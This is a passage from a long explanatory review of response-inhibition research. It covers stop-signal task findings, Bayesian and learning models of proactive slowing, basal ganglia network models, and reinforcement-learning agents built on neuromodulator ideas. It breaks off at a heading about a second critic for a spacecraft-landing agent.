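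Single-cell recordings can at least separate rarity from stopping at a later stage. In *A selective role for ventromedial subthalamic nucleus in inhibitory control*, monkeys saw a blue signal on 25% of trials. It meant stop if they had started to reach for a target, and reach if they had been keeping still. A neuron that only registers a rare event should respond equally in both cases, while one that stops movements should respond mainly in the first. The neurons with a role in stopping were in the ventromedial (lower, inner) part of the subthalamic nucleus. *Subthalamic nucleus gamma activity* cites recordings in people of two separate groups of cells in this nucleus, one more active during successful stops and the other during movements. The rats' subthalamic cells responded whether or not the animal stopped, so researchers may have recorded from different groups of cells in different species.

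## Models that compute when to stop

Researchers can use the race model to measure how fast a subject goes and stops, but not to predict how either speed will change if stop signals become more common or errors are penalized more heavily. Several later models were designed to derive both speeds from what the subject expects and the penalty for each kind of error.

### More frequent stop signals and higher stakes

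*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* describes two online experiments, with 41 and 46 psychology students, in which the stop signal appeared on 20% of trials in some blocks and 50% in others. The students knew which kind of block they were in.

| Average per student | Experiment 1: 20% | Experiment 1: 50% | Experiment 2: 20% | Experiment 2: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go time | 427 ms | 500 ms | 430 ms | 521 ms |
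| Stop-signal delay | 185 ms | 260 ms | 182 ms | 275 ms |
| Wrong key on go trials | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Missed go trials | 0.8% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| SSRT | 235 ms | 224 ms | 243 ms | 231 ms |

When stop signals were frequent, the students responded 73 and 91 milliseconds later, although they had been told not to wait. The staircase lengthened the stop-signal delay by about as much, so their share of successful stops rose by only about two percentage points. Their SSRT was also 11 to 12 milliseconds shorter. Earlier experiments with 12 to 28 people had mostly found differences in the same direction, but none was significant.

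Giuffrida, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral strategies and pupillary response in a rewarded stop-signal task*, varied the payoffs instead. A cue before each trial told 25 people how many points they could earn. Their go times averaged 789 milliseconds when a correct press earned 30 points and a correct stop 5, 826 when each earned 17, and 871 when a stop earned 30 and a press 5. Their SSRTs were 240, 255 and 252 milliseconds respectively, and did not differ significantly.

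Expecting a stop signal also affects behavior within a session. In an experiment reported in *Using subjective expectations to model the neural underpinnings of proactive inhibition*, people indicated whether they expected a stop signal. They stopped successfully on 59% of stop trials when they expected a signal and on 46% when they did not. Rats start moving later when they expect a stop signal, according to *Globus pallidus dynamics reveal covert strategies for behavioral inhibition*.

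### A model that weighs pressing against waiting

*Rational Decision-Making in Inhibitory Control* (Shenoy and Yu, 2011) divides each trial into short time steps. At each step, the subject receives noisy information about the arrow and the stop signal, updates their beliefs, and then presses left, presses right or waits one more step. The trial counts as a stop if the subject waits until the deadline. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* (Ma and Yu, 2016) restates the equations and uses them to simulate new experiments.

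The first belief is *d*, the probability that the arrow points right. After a new piece of information *x*, Bayes' rule gives

new d = d f₁(x) / [d f₁(x) + (1 − d) f₀(x)]

where f₁(x) is the probability of receiving *x* if the arrow points right, and f₀(x) the probability if it points left. In the simulations, *x* is simply a hint, "left" or "right", that is correct with a fixed probability. If hints are correct 70% of the time, one hint of "right" raises *d* from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 84%.

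The second belief is *z*, the probability that the stop signal has already appeared. It is harder to update because the signal can appear at any step. The subject first allows for the chance *h* that it has just appeared, and then takes account of the new hint *y*:

z′ = z + (1 − z) h

new z = z′ g₁(y) / [z′ g₁(y) + (1 − z′) g₀(y)]

Here g₁(y) and g₀(y) are the probabilities of the hint with and without a stop signal. The chance *h* depends on the share of stop trials, *r*, and on *q*, the probability that the signal appears at a given step of a stop trial if it has not appeared before (so the mean delay is 1/q steps):

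h = r q (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ / [r (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ + 1 − r]

A press counts as a stop error even if it comes before the stop signal, so the subject also needs *s*, the probability that the current trial is a stop trial at all:

s = z + (1 − z) × r (1 − q)ᵗ / [r (1 − q)ᵗ + 1 − r]

The fraction is the probability that a stop signal is still to come. If stop signals appear on 25% of trials, after a mean delay of ten steps, this probability falls to about 10% after ten steps without a signal and 4% after twenty.

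The subject then needs to know what each outcome costs. Shenoy and Yu set the cost of a wrong key press on a go trial at 1 and measure everything else against it:

cost of a trial = c × number of steps + c_s for a press on a stop trial + 1 for a wrong key on a go trial + 1 for no press on a go trial

The constant *c* is the cost of one step of delay, and *c_s* is the cost of a stop error. At step *t*, the expected cost of pressing is

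Q(press) = c t + c_s s + (1 − s) × min(d, 1 − d)

The last term is the risk of pressing the wrong key, given that the subject chooses the more likely one. The loss from waiting depends on what the subject will do later, so the model works backwards from the deadline, step *D*. A subject who has not pressed by then incurs a loss of cD + (1 − s), since failing to press is an error only on a go trial. At the step before, the loss from waiting is the average of this amount over everything the subject might observe next. At each earlier step, it is the average of the smaller of the two losses at the next step, from pressing or from waiting. This technique, called dynamic programming, gives the best choice for every combination of beliefs at every step.

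The resulting policy is to press when the arrow's direction is fairly certain and a stop trial is unlikely, and to wait otherwise. As the deadline approaches, less certainty is needed to press.

### Why slowing down can be the best policy

A simplified case shows how the costs change the decision. Ten steps have passed without a stop signal, and the subject is sure which way the arrow points and would notice a stop signal at once. The subject can press now, or wait ten more steps and then press unless a signal has appeared. The table compares the expected costs of these two choices from this point on, with a mean delay of ten steps and a deadline at step 50. Each step costs 0.002, as in Ma and Yu's simulations.

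| Share of stop trials | Cost of a stop error | Press now | Wait ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.053 |

If stop signals are rare or the penalty for stop errors is small, the subject should press at once. If stop signals become more frequent or the penalty grows, the loss from waiting is smaller than the loss from the errors it prevents. Proactive slowing is then the best policy, even though it breaks the experimenter's instruction not to wait.

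In the model, slowing helps because it gives the stop signal more time to appear. A staircase removes most of this benefit, because it presents the signal later when people press more slowly. Giuffrida and colleagues used a staircase and found no clear relationship between how much people changed their speed with the payoffs and how efficiently they earned points. The model can explain slowing in such experiments only if people act as though the delays did not depend on their own speed.

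### How SSRT arises without a stop process

The model stops by repeatedly deciding to wait, without a separate stop process. Recognising a stop signal from noisy hints takes time. In Ma and Yu's simulations, each hint about the stop signal is correct 72% of the time. If the subject believes there is a 2% chance that the signal has appeared, it takes five hints in a row that it has to raise this to about 70%. If, before then, pressing has a lower expected loss than waiting, the subject presses and fails to stop.

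The simulated subject therefore behaves much like someone with a go process and a stop process. Later signals cause more failed stops, and failed stops are faster on average than go responses because they happen when the information about the arrow is unusually clear. An experimenter could also calculate an SSRT from the simulated trials in the usual way.

In this model, SSRT depends on signal clarity, expectations and penalties, so it isn't a fixed measure of a person's ability to stop. If frequent stop signals raise the starting belief from 2% to 5%, four hints are enough instead of five. This could explain the shorter SSRTs in *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*.

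Shenoy and Yu compared the model with a 2009 experiment by Leotti and Wager, who rewarded people for fast responses and penalised stop errors. When Leotti and Wager shifted the payoffs in favour of stopping, people responded later and made fewer stop errors, and their SSRT changed. The model reproduced all three changes.

Shenoy and Yu do not claim that the brain solves these equations. They fitted the simulated trials with a version of the race model in which evidence for a response builds up at some rate until it reaches a threshold, with an added fixed delay, and the stop process takes a constant time. This simple race closely matched the full model, but its SSRT had to change with the penalty for a stop error. The fixed delay also had to grow, while the rate and threshold hardly changed. The brain could therefore run something like a race and adjust it to the circumstances.

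Some neurons become active when a monkey cancels an eye movement, which does not fit well with a model that treats stopping as only waiting. *Stop paying attention* therefore adds Stop as a third choice, alongside going and waiting. Shenoy and Yu had already planned such a version to account for the physiology.

### Tests of the cost model

Ma and Yu tested whether a harder go task also affects stopping. Twenty people watched moving dots and pressed a key to show which way they were drifting. In different blocks, 8%, 15% or 85% of the dots moved in the same direction, and a tone signalled a stop on 25% of trials. The model predicted that with clearer motion, people would respond faster, fail to stop more often and have shorter SSRTs. All three happened, though the difference in SSRT was significant only between the hardest and easiest conditions, in a one-sided test. (The paper's abstract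 gives the opposite direction for SSRT, but the simulations and data agree.)

Ma and Yu conclude that the result contradicts the race model's assumption of independence. The result does not establish this, because the race model allows a harder go task to slow both processes on average. The SSRTs may also be inaccurate, because a third of the delays were 100 or 200 milliseconds, in or near the range where Bissett and colleagues found that the race model fails. Ma and Yu say it is unclear why SSRT changes with difficulty even in their own model.

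The experiment tests the direction of the effects but not their size. Participants lost 50 points for a stop error, 50 for a go error and up to 33 for delay. In the model's units, the penalty was 1 for a stop error and 0.66 for waiting until the deadline. The simulations instead used 0.4 and 0.1, values adapted from Shenoy and Yu. A stricter test would use the real penalties, and would use a separate task without stop signals to estimate how clearly each person sees the motion, as Ma and Yu suggest.

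*Looking before you leap* (Liddle, Scerif and colleagues, 2009) explains motivation differently. In its model, a motivated subject holds back the go response before the arrow appears, so that the press falls in the period with the best chance of success on either kind of trial. This delays responses without shortening SSRT. Giuffrida and colleagues' results fit this account better than they fit Shenoy and Yu's, because the payoffs changed go times by 82 milliseconds but did not significantly change SSRT. However, with 25 people, the study could easily have missed a change in SSRT of about 10 milliseconds, the size that frequency produced in the Ghent experiments. Leotti and Wager's results favour Shenoy and Yu's account.

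Trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts, complicate the comparison further. When Giuffrida and colleagues allowed for them, the estimated SSRT fell sharply, for instance from 240 to 134 milliseconds when going earned the most. They also report that the payoffs affected how often these failures occurred. People may respond to payoffs by changing how closely they watch for the signal, whereas the cost model assumes that they always take in all the information they receive.

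*Electrophysiological Evidence for Distinct Proactive Control Mechanisms in a Stop-Signal Task* reports that people slowed down and stopped more successfully when stop signals were likely, but those who slowed more did not improve more. This finding also counts against any model in which people stop more often because they slow down. However, the slowing and the improvement are both differences between noisy averages, so a real correlation between them could have gone undetected.

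### Learning what to expect

In the basic cost model, the subject already knows how often stop signals come and when. In Ma and Yu (2015), *Statistical learning and adaptive decision-making underlie human response time variability*, simulated subjects estimate both from experience. They assume that the share of stop trials stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α and otherwise takes a new, random value:

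P(share on this trial) = α × P(share, given the trials so far) + (1 − α) × P₀(share)

P₀ describes what the subject expects before any experience. With α = 0.75, the value that best fitted the human data, people act as if the share of stop trials changed once every four trials on average. If a subject first expects 25% of trials to be stop trials, one stop trial raises that expectation to about 30%, and a second in a row raises it to about 33%.

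For the stop-signal delay, the model uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts over time. After each stop trial,

new expected delay = old expected delay + K × (observed delay − old expected delay)

The gain *K* is larger when the subject is less certain of the old estimate. With the fitted values and a stop trial every fourth trial, *K* settles at about 0.58, so a delay of 500 milliseconds would raise an expected delay of 300 milliseconds to about 416.

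The cost model then predicts slower responses when the subject expects either more stop signals or later ones. In 18 of 20 people, the two expectations together significantly predicted go times. They explained 47% of the variation on average, and the expected frequency alone explained 35%. Ma and Yu had first averaged the go times over trials with similar expectations, which removes much of the random variation. The model would explain much less of the variation between single responses.

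The true share of stop trials stayed at about 25% in this experiment, so the assumption that conditions keep changing was wrong. People still reacted to chance runs of stop trials. They also behaved the same way in both halves of the session, showing no sign of learning that conditions were stable.

### A network built on the basal ganglia

The cost model specifies which choice is best but not how neurons make it. *A Computational Model of Inhibitory Control in Frontal Cortex and Basal Ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2013) simulates the pathways between the frontal cortex, basal ganglia and superior colliculus as connected groups of neurons. "Go" cells in the striatum belong to the direct pathway and can lift the inhibition of a particular eye movement, while "NoGo" cells belong to the indirect pathway and can strengthen that inhibition. The eyes move when activity in the colliculus reaches a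 threshold.

The network was built mainly for tasks in which a person must replace a habitual response with another. In the antisaccade task, for example, a light appears on one side and the person must look to the other. If the light is on the left, the simulated network does the following:

1. Strong connections from the visual input start to prepare a movement to the left.
2. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal area that combines the rule with the position of the light, starts to prepare a movement to the right.
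3. Another frontal area, the anterior cingulate cortex, responds to the conflict between the two plans and activates the subthalamic nucleus. This strengthens the inhibition of all eye movements and so gives the network more time.
4. The prefrontal cortex activates NoGo cells for the left movement, which suppress only that movement.
5. It then activates Go cells for the right movement, and the eyes move to the right.

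The third step is a fast, global pause, and the fourth is slower, selective inhibition. Schmidt and Berke later proposed a similar order for rats, although their second stage does not use NoGo cells in this way.

For the stop-signal task, Wiecki and Frank add the right inferior frontal gyrus to their network and treat stopping as global inhibition, since no other movement has to follow. They report that the extended network reproduces the main behavioural results and recordings from the task. For tasks with a replacement response, it also reproduces the distributions of response times, the effects of brain damage and drugs, and the order in which several frontal areas, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus become active.

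One set of parameters reproduces this broad range of findings, but Wiecki and Frank aimed only for qualitative matches. An area counts as a match if its activity rises or falls at the right stage of the task, regardless of the size of the change. With so many adjustable connections, a different network could probably produce the same patterns. The network is useful because researchers can remove or weaken one part and compare the result with an animal or patient in which the same part is damaged.

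The network only partly fits Eagle and colleagues' results from rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus. It can explain the rats' faster go responses but not their normal stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), since the network should take longer to stop without this nucleus.

### Learning from two kinds of error

Wiecki and Frank's network uses dopamine as a learning signal. A burst of dopamine after a better outcome than expected strengthens the connections to the active Go cells, while a dip after a worse one strengthens those to the NoGo cells. These changes in dopamine represent the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also use this error to learn.

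The neuroscientists Kyle Dunovan and Timothy Verstynen combined this kind of learning with a go process that builds up to a threshold. In their task, people have to press at a target moment but cancel the press if a stop signal appears. In the model, pressing too early or too late changes how fast the go process builds up, and failing to stop raises the threshold.

If a go process rises by 0.2 units per millisecond, it reaches a threshold of 100 after 500 milliseconds. A person who pressed 20 milliseconds too early could correct this by lowering the rate to 0.192. After a failed stop, raising the threshold to 104 would delay the next press by the same 20 milliseconds. Researchers can distinguish the two changes because a lower rate makes noisy response times more variable than a higher threshold with the same average. Adjusting the rate for timing and the threshold for caution would let the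 person become more cautious after a failed stop without losing what they had learned about timing.

Smith, Lipsett and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal response to negative feedback in a stop signal task*, looked for such a double learning signal in the brain. They scanned 217 adults doing a stop-signal task in which about one trial in seven had a stop signal. About 5 to 10 seconds after the signal, activity in the striatum was higher following successful stops than failed ones. Two frontal areas did not show this late difference. Smith and colleagues modelled the prediction error as

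prediction error = β₁ × change in expected share of stop trials + β₂ × change in expected stop-signal delay + noise

The researchers could not observe the expected delay, so they used the change in the person's response time after the stop trial instead. Both terms helped predict activity in the striatum, and activity was slightly lower when people slowed more afterwards. But all the predictors together, including whether the stop had failed, explained only 5.7% of the variation.

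The result is compatible with learning from prediction errors but is weak evidence for two separate learning signals. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that in this task a prediction error is hard to distinguish from a simple response to success or failure. They also set the expected share of stop trials equal to the proportion in the session so far. After 100 trials, one more stop trial raises that proportion by less than one percentage point, while in Ma and Yu's learning model it can raise the expectation by about five percentage points. If people mostly remember the last few trials, as their response times suggest, Smith and colleagues tested the scans against the wrong learning rule.

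### How experiments could tell the models apart

The models partly answer different questions, so more than one could be right. For example, the brain could use a network like Wiecki and Frank's to approximate the policy that Shenoy and Yu calculate. But the models make different assumptions, some of which can be tested.

| Model | What it explains best | Main assumption | Result that would count against it |
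|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian cost model | Slower responses when stop signals are common or stop errors expensive | People choose the action with the lowest expected cost | Slowing that does not follow the real payoffs, measured in advance |
| Learning from recent trials | Slower responses after several stop trials or long delays | People expect conditions to change every few trials | No slowing after successful stops |
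| Learning from two kinds of error | Separate adjustment of timing and caution | Failed stops raise the threshold and timing errors change the rate | Equal slowing after successful and failed stops |
| Basal ganglia network | The order of activity across brain areas and the effects of damage | The subthalamic nucleus can hold back all movements | Normal stopping without the subthalamic nucleus |

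The cost model is the hardest to refute. If participants slow down more than the payoffs justify, a defender of the model can say that participants dislike stop errors more than the points reflect. The model makes a firm prediction only if the experimenter fixes the costs before seeing the results.

A simpler test compares responses after successful and failed stops. In Ma and Yu's learning model, people should slow down after either outcome, because both involve a stop signal. In Dunovan and Verstynen's model, the threshold should rise, and so slow responses, only after a failed stop. Giuffrida and colleagues found no slowing after successful stops, which favours learning from errors. But the payoffs in their experiment changed from trial to trial, so people may have responded to the current cue rather than to what had just happened.

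A higher threshold makes people wait for more evidence about the arrow, so they should also press the wrong key less often. The growing fixed delay in Shenoy and Yu's simplified race would make them slower but no more accurate. In the Ghent experiments, wrong presses fell from about 2% to just over 1% when stop signals were frequent, which suggests a higher threshold. However, Shenoy and Yu derived the fixed delay for changes in payoff, and people may respond differently to changes in how often stop signals appear.

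Wiecki and Frank's network predicts that the background level of dopamine should affect tasks in which one response must replace another, but not the global inhibition that the stop-signal task requires. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, have longer SSRTs. This seems to contradict the prediction, but their slower movement could also explain it. A better test would be to give healthy people a drug that changes dopamine levels and measure their SSRT, visuomotor deadtime and antisaccade performance in the same session.

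## Agents with brain-inspired learning rules

Wiecki and Frank built their network to explain how people and animals stop. Robertazzi, Vissani and colleagues (2022), robotics researchers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, used related ideas to build an artificial agent that learns to stop. In *Brain-inspired meta-reinforcement learning cognitive control in conflictual inhibition decision-making task*, they tested the agent on a go/no-go task and a stop-signal task. The agent adjusts how it learns while it is learning, an idea from the neuroscientist Kenji Doya.

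### Doya's theory of learning settings

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent must choose several settings before training, such as how strongly each new experience changes what the agent has learned. Settings that suit one task may fail in another, so experts usually find them by trial and error. Animals adapt to new surroundings without an expert's help. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, proposed that the brain adjusts its own settings through neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of cells deep in the brain release over wide areas.

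The theory uses the standard equations of reinforcement learning, which Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, also set out. Suppose an agent in situation *s* has an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come. It acts, receives a reward *r* and reaches a new situation s′. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the reward prediction error, extended to include later rewards. The agent then corrects its estimate:

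new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

It also estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and chooses each action with probability

P(a) = exp[βQ(s, a)] / Σ exp[βQ(s, b)], summed over all actions b

Doya assigned one neuromodulator to each Greek letter.

| Symbol | What it controls | Neuromodulator |
|---|---|---|
| δ, the prediction error | The direction and size of each correction | Dopamine |
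| γ, the discount factor | How much later rewards count | Serotonin |
| β, the inverse temperature | How reliably the agent picks the action it values most | Noradrenaline |
| α, the learning rate | How far one experience changes an estimate | Acetylcholine |

With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate reflects roughly the last ten outcomes. A much lower rate makes learning slow, and a much higher one makes the estimates swing back and forth. The inverse temperature should start low, so that the agent tries many actions, and rise as it learns which ones are rewarded.

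The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent waits for a stop signal. In the simple reward scheme described earlier, an agent that always presses at once gets an average reward of 0.75. An agent that waits 20 steps, until the last possible stop signal has passed, gets a reward of 1, discounted to γ²⁰. This is 0.82 if γ is 0.99 and 0.67 if γ is 0.98, so an agent should learn to wait if γ is 0.99 and to press at once if it is 0.98. In Doya's account, the higher γ corresponds to more serotonin.

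The evidence for the theory is uneven. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, treats the link between dopamine and prediction errors as established. Serotonin cells in rats fire more while the animals wait for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating these cells with light makes animals more willing to wait. But they also seem to help animals switch when the better choice changes, and in 2021 Grossman and colleagues proposed that serotonin affects the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. Noradrenaline is also hard to reduce to one number, because its short bursts seem to favour the best-known action, while its steady activity favours trying others.

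The equations can work in an artificial agent even if Doya assigned the chemicals wrongly, so an agent's success in learning with them is not evidence that his assignments are correct.

### An outer loop that tunes the inner one

Doya's theory links each setting to a chemical, but an agent also needs a rule for changing the settings. Schweighofer and Doya proposed one that works like trial and error at a higher level. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the equations above. The outer loop does the following:

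1. Add a small random amount to a setting, for instance raising γ from 0.95 to 0.96.
2. Let the inner loop continue with the changed setting.
3. Check whether the agent now earns more reward than before.
4. If it does, move the setting further in that direction.

The rule was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent saw one of four images and pressed one of two buttons. Its choice determined the immediate gain or loss and which image came next. In the other, the agent had to control a moving system. The outer loop found suitable settings for both tasks and could adjust them when the environment changed.

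The designer must still choose settings for the outer loop, two that apply throughout and three for each neuromodulator. Schweighofer and Doya themselves ask whether these would need yet another loop to tune them. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* describes a model in which a loop between the frontal cortex and the brainstem tunes the learning rate and the responses to reward and effort. That model worked with the same parameters in every simulation, which is somewhat reassuring.

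Robertazzi and colleagues call their method meta-reinforcement learning because an outer loop adjusts the learning of an inner one. In work from 2018 that the OIST chapter describes, the same term refers to a network with a memory that, after long training, adapts to new versions of a task without further changes to its connections.

### Testing the agent with a hold signal

The inner loop of the Pisa agent follows an existing model of how the cortex and basal ganglia learn. The outer loop changes the settings using rules that imitate the dynamics of the brain's main neurotransmitters. Robertazzi describes the tests in her doctoral thesis, *Brain-inspired meta-learning for response inhibition during decision-making in artificial agents* (2024). In the go/no-go test, a hold signal came before the agent started to move, so the agent had to restrain an action. In the stop-signal test, the signal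 came at an unpredictable moment after the agent had started to move, so it had to cancel the movement.

Experimenters who test people measure the stop-signal delay from the arrow, but Robertazzi measured it from the start of the action. This makes her version a purer test of cancellation, because every successful stop interrupts a movement, which isn't true of many successful stops in people. The agent also gains nothing by waiting before it moves, because that delays the hold signal too. The serotonin setting therefore can't improve stopping just by making the agent wait longer at the start of a trial, as it did in the example above.

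After a short learning phase, the agent reacted to the hold signal in both tasks. Robertazzi and colleagues report that overall accuracy and correct inhibition increased significantly and that SSRT became shorter. They also varied the settings to see how each affected behaviour, focusing on how serotonin changes dopamine release.

In this first version, serotonin acted on dopamine in an open loop, meaning that its influence did not depend on how the agent was performing. In the second study in her thesis, Robertazzi closed the loop, so that serotonin and dopamine regulated each other and their levels followed the agent's learning needs. The closed-loop version had better correct inhibition, SSRT and accuracy than the open-loop version.

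### What the improvements could mean

An agent that has never encountered a hold signal can't be expected to stop for one. If the 2022 gains were measured against the untrained agent, they show that the agent learned the task, but an agent with sensible fixed settings might have learned it too. The comparison between the open and closed loops is better evidence about the outer loop, since both versions learned. Even so, a controller that adjusts itself will easily outperform a badly chosen fixed value, so a fair comparison would use an agent with the best fixed settings that a thorough search can find.

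The shorter SSRT is also ambiguous. Suppose that at every step after the hold signal, the agent chooses whether to cancel its movement or continue, and that it values cancelling at 0.6 and continuing at 0.4. With an inverse temperature (β) of 1, it cancels with a probability of 55% at each step, which takes 1.8 steps on average. With a β of 10, the probability is 88% and the average is 1.1 steps. Stopping time falls by more than a third because the agent chooses less randomly, even though it has learned nothing new about the hold signal. A researcher could check for this by resetting β to its starting value after training and measuring SSRT again.

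Robertazzi also used the agent to produce hypotheses about the brain. She varied how serotonin affects two dopamine pathways, one to the frontal cortex and limbic areas and the other to the striatum, and examined how this changed the agent's stopping. Dopamine and serotonin do interact in the striatum. In recordings described by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, dopamine inhibited a common type of striatal cell and serotonin excited the same cells. This makes her approach plausible, but the simulated agent's response to a drop in serotonin follows from the equations she chose. Testing whether a brain responds the same way would require experiments with drugs or recordings in animals and people.

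Scientists can also simulate the circuit purely for brain research, without building a robot controller around it. Clapp et al. (2024) present CBGTPy, software that models the pathways between the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, includes dopamine-dependent learning, and can run the stop-signal task. Users can stimulate one simulated structure and observe the effect, as experimenters do with rats.

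### Impulsive and cautious agents in *Mood Swings*

Fumarola and Ruan (2025), in *Mood Swings*, applied Doya's idea to impulsiveness in a broader sense, without using a stop signal. In their study at Amazon Web Services, the agent moves through a maze like Pac-Man's, collecting pellets and avoiding four ghosts. Three numbers determine how much risk it learns to take.

The full manuscript, Fumarola and Ruan's *Mood Manifolds*, explains the method. The agent is an actor-critic, a common design in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Two of the three numbers change the prediction error from which both parts learn:

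δ = k_DA × [r − k_risk × danger + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The danger is 1/(1 + d), where *d* is the distance to the nearest threatening ghost. With k_risk at 1, a ghost one cell away reduces the value of a 1-point pellet to half a point. k_DA stands for dopamine and multiplies the whole error, while k_ent encourages the actor to vary its choices. Fumarola and Ruan attribute both k_risk and k_ent to serotonin, although neither is the discount factor that Doya assigned to serotonin.

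They trained agents with 36 combinations of the three numbers, with five agents per combination and 50,000 episodes per agent. They repeated the experiment in MiniHack, a game in which the agent crosses rooms with lava and spikes. The table shows four of the combinations.

| k_DA, k_ent, k_risk | Maze: average return | Maze: fatal collisions | MiniHack: average return | MiniHack: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
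| 1, 0, 0 (ordinary agent) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| 4, 0, 0 ("high dopamine") | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
| 1, 0.05, 1 ("high serotonin") | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
| 4, 0.05, 1 (both) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

Agents that earned more also died more often. The danger penalty made agents more cautious, since in the maze the penalty alone reduced collisions to 0.7%, while varied choices alone left them at 2.5%. An agent that loses points near ghosts learns to take wider paths around them, much as a person slows down when stop errors are penalized more heavily. Its low collision rate does not show that it can cancel an action any faster.

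The effect of k_DA is harder to explain. Fumarola and Ruan trained the network with Adam, a standard method that divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. If k_ent is zero, multiplying every error by four should therefore largely cancel out, apart from the effect of their cap on large updates. It is unclear from the training method why collisions doubled in the maze and deaths tripled in MiniHack.

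### Changing the mood of a trained agent

Fumarola and Ruan also claimed that rewriting the three numbers could switch a trained agent from bold to cautious mid-episode, without changing the network. This would matter for stopping, because a warning could then change the agent's behaviour at once. But in the equations the numbers only affect training. After that, the actor chooses its actions from its observations, which don't include the three numbers. The manuscript includes a graph of an agent becoming more careful after a switch, but its caption describes the curves as illustrative.

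*Knobs of the Mind*, which Ruan, Fumarola and Torres presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, applies a version of the idea to a four-legged robot. One of the numbers still has an effect after training because it sets how random the final choice is, much like Doya's β. In their slides, Fumarola and Ruan report that collisions rose from 2.5% to 11.7% without the danger penalty. According to the equations in the slides, however, the penalty affects only the training of the critic, so changing it later should make no difference to a frozen network.

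*Mood Manifolds: A Neuromodulatory Control Surface for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a rewritten version of the manuscript, contains a short proof that numbers used only in training cannot steer an agent afterwards. The network therefore receives the three numbers as input. Each training episode uses a different combination, and a single agent learns how to behave under all of them. Fumarola and Ruan now present this as a practical way to control an agent rather than as a literal model of the brain's chemistry.

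One experiment with the new agent comes closer to a stop-signal test. The agent starts in a bold mood. When the critic's estimate of danger crosses a threshold, an alarm triggers a controller that shifts the three numbers to a cautious mood over ten steps. In the maze, the switch reduced the probability of a collision after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%. In MiniHack, it reduced deaths from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent also lost 9.6% of the reward it could still have collected. Agents whose numbers affected only training suffered about as much harm after an alarm as ordinary agents did.

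The alarm comes from the agent's own estimate of danger, so the agent does not have to recognise an outside signal or learn what it means. The ten-step shift also limits how fast the agent's behaviour can change, so timing the change would partly mean timing the controller. Most importantly, each move in the maze takes a single step, so the agent never has a half-finished move to cancel, although it can abandon its route after an alarm and choose a safer one.

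## Deep reinforcement learning agents that meet an unexpected obstacle

In *Soft Actor-Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Faster Retraining*, Ide, Mićović and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then added a bomb that appeared near the landing pad after the descent had begun. A landing takes many steps, unlike a move in the maze of *Mood Swings*, and the agent can change course at any of them. The group, most of whom worked at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, mainly wanted to retrain an agent quickly when a new demand conflicts with what it has already learned. They also describe the lander task as similar to the stop-signal task, and Ide had earlier studied stopping in people, in a 2013 brain-imaging study with Shenoy and Yu.

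### The lander and the bomb

The agent starts near the top of the screen and fires its engines to land between two flags. It observes eight numbers, which give its position, angle and velocities and whether its legs touch the ground. Ide and colleagues added four more for the corners of a bomb. In go trials, which have no bomb, these four are dummy values throughout. In stop trials, which have one, the real coordinates replace the dummy values once the lander has descended to a height between 0.9 and 1.1, on a scale where the ground is 0 and the top of the screen is 1.4. The centre of the bomb is 0.1 to 0.5 above the ground, so the lander is still 0.4 to 1.0 above it when the coordinates appear. Half of the episodes have a bomb by default.

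| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving from the top of the screen to the pad | 100 to 140 in total |
| Landing successfully | +100 |
| Each leg touching the ground | +10 |
| Crashing | −100 |
| Hitting the bomb | −150 |
| Firing the engine | −0.3 per frame |
| Time | −0.1 per frame |

The time penalty replaces the instruction to respond quickly. It is small, since a descent that takes 100 frames longer lowers the score by only 10 points, plus any deduction for extra fuel.

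### How soft actor-critic learns

The agent learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method of deep reinforcement learning, in which the actor (the policy) and the critic (which estimates Q(s, a)) are neural networks. SAC looks for the policy that maximises

Σ E[rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ))]

H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. With two possible actions, H is 0.69 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0.33 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. The temperature α sets how much weight H gets. It corresponds to 1/β in Doya's scheme, not to his learning rate, which is also written α.

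The agent stores every step in a replay buffer, a memory of situations, actions, rewards and next situations, and trains on random samples from it. The critic adjusts its estimates to reduce

J_Q = E[½(Q(s, a) − (r + γV(s′)))²]

Here V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) over the actions the policy might take next. The loss is therefore half the squared temporal-difference error, with a bonus for variety. The actor adjusts the policy to reduce

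J_π = E[α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a)]

The first term keeps the policy from converging on one action too early, and the second makes actions with a high estimated value more likely.

Retraining can go wrong because a single critic has to learn that flying straight to the pad is good in an ordinary episode but disastrous when there is a bomb. While it learns about the bomb, its value estimates for ordinary landings can become less accurate, which makes the policy worse too.

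### A second critic for the bomb

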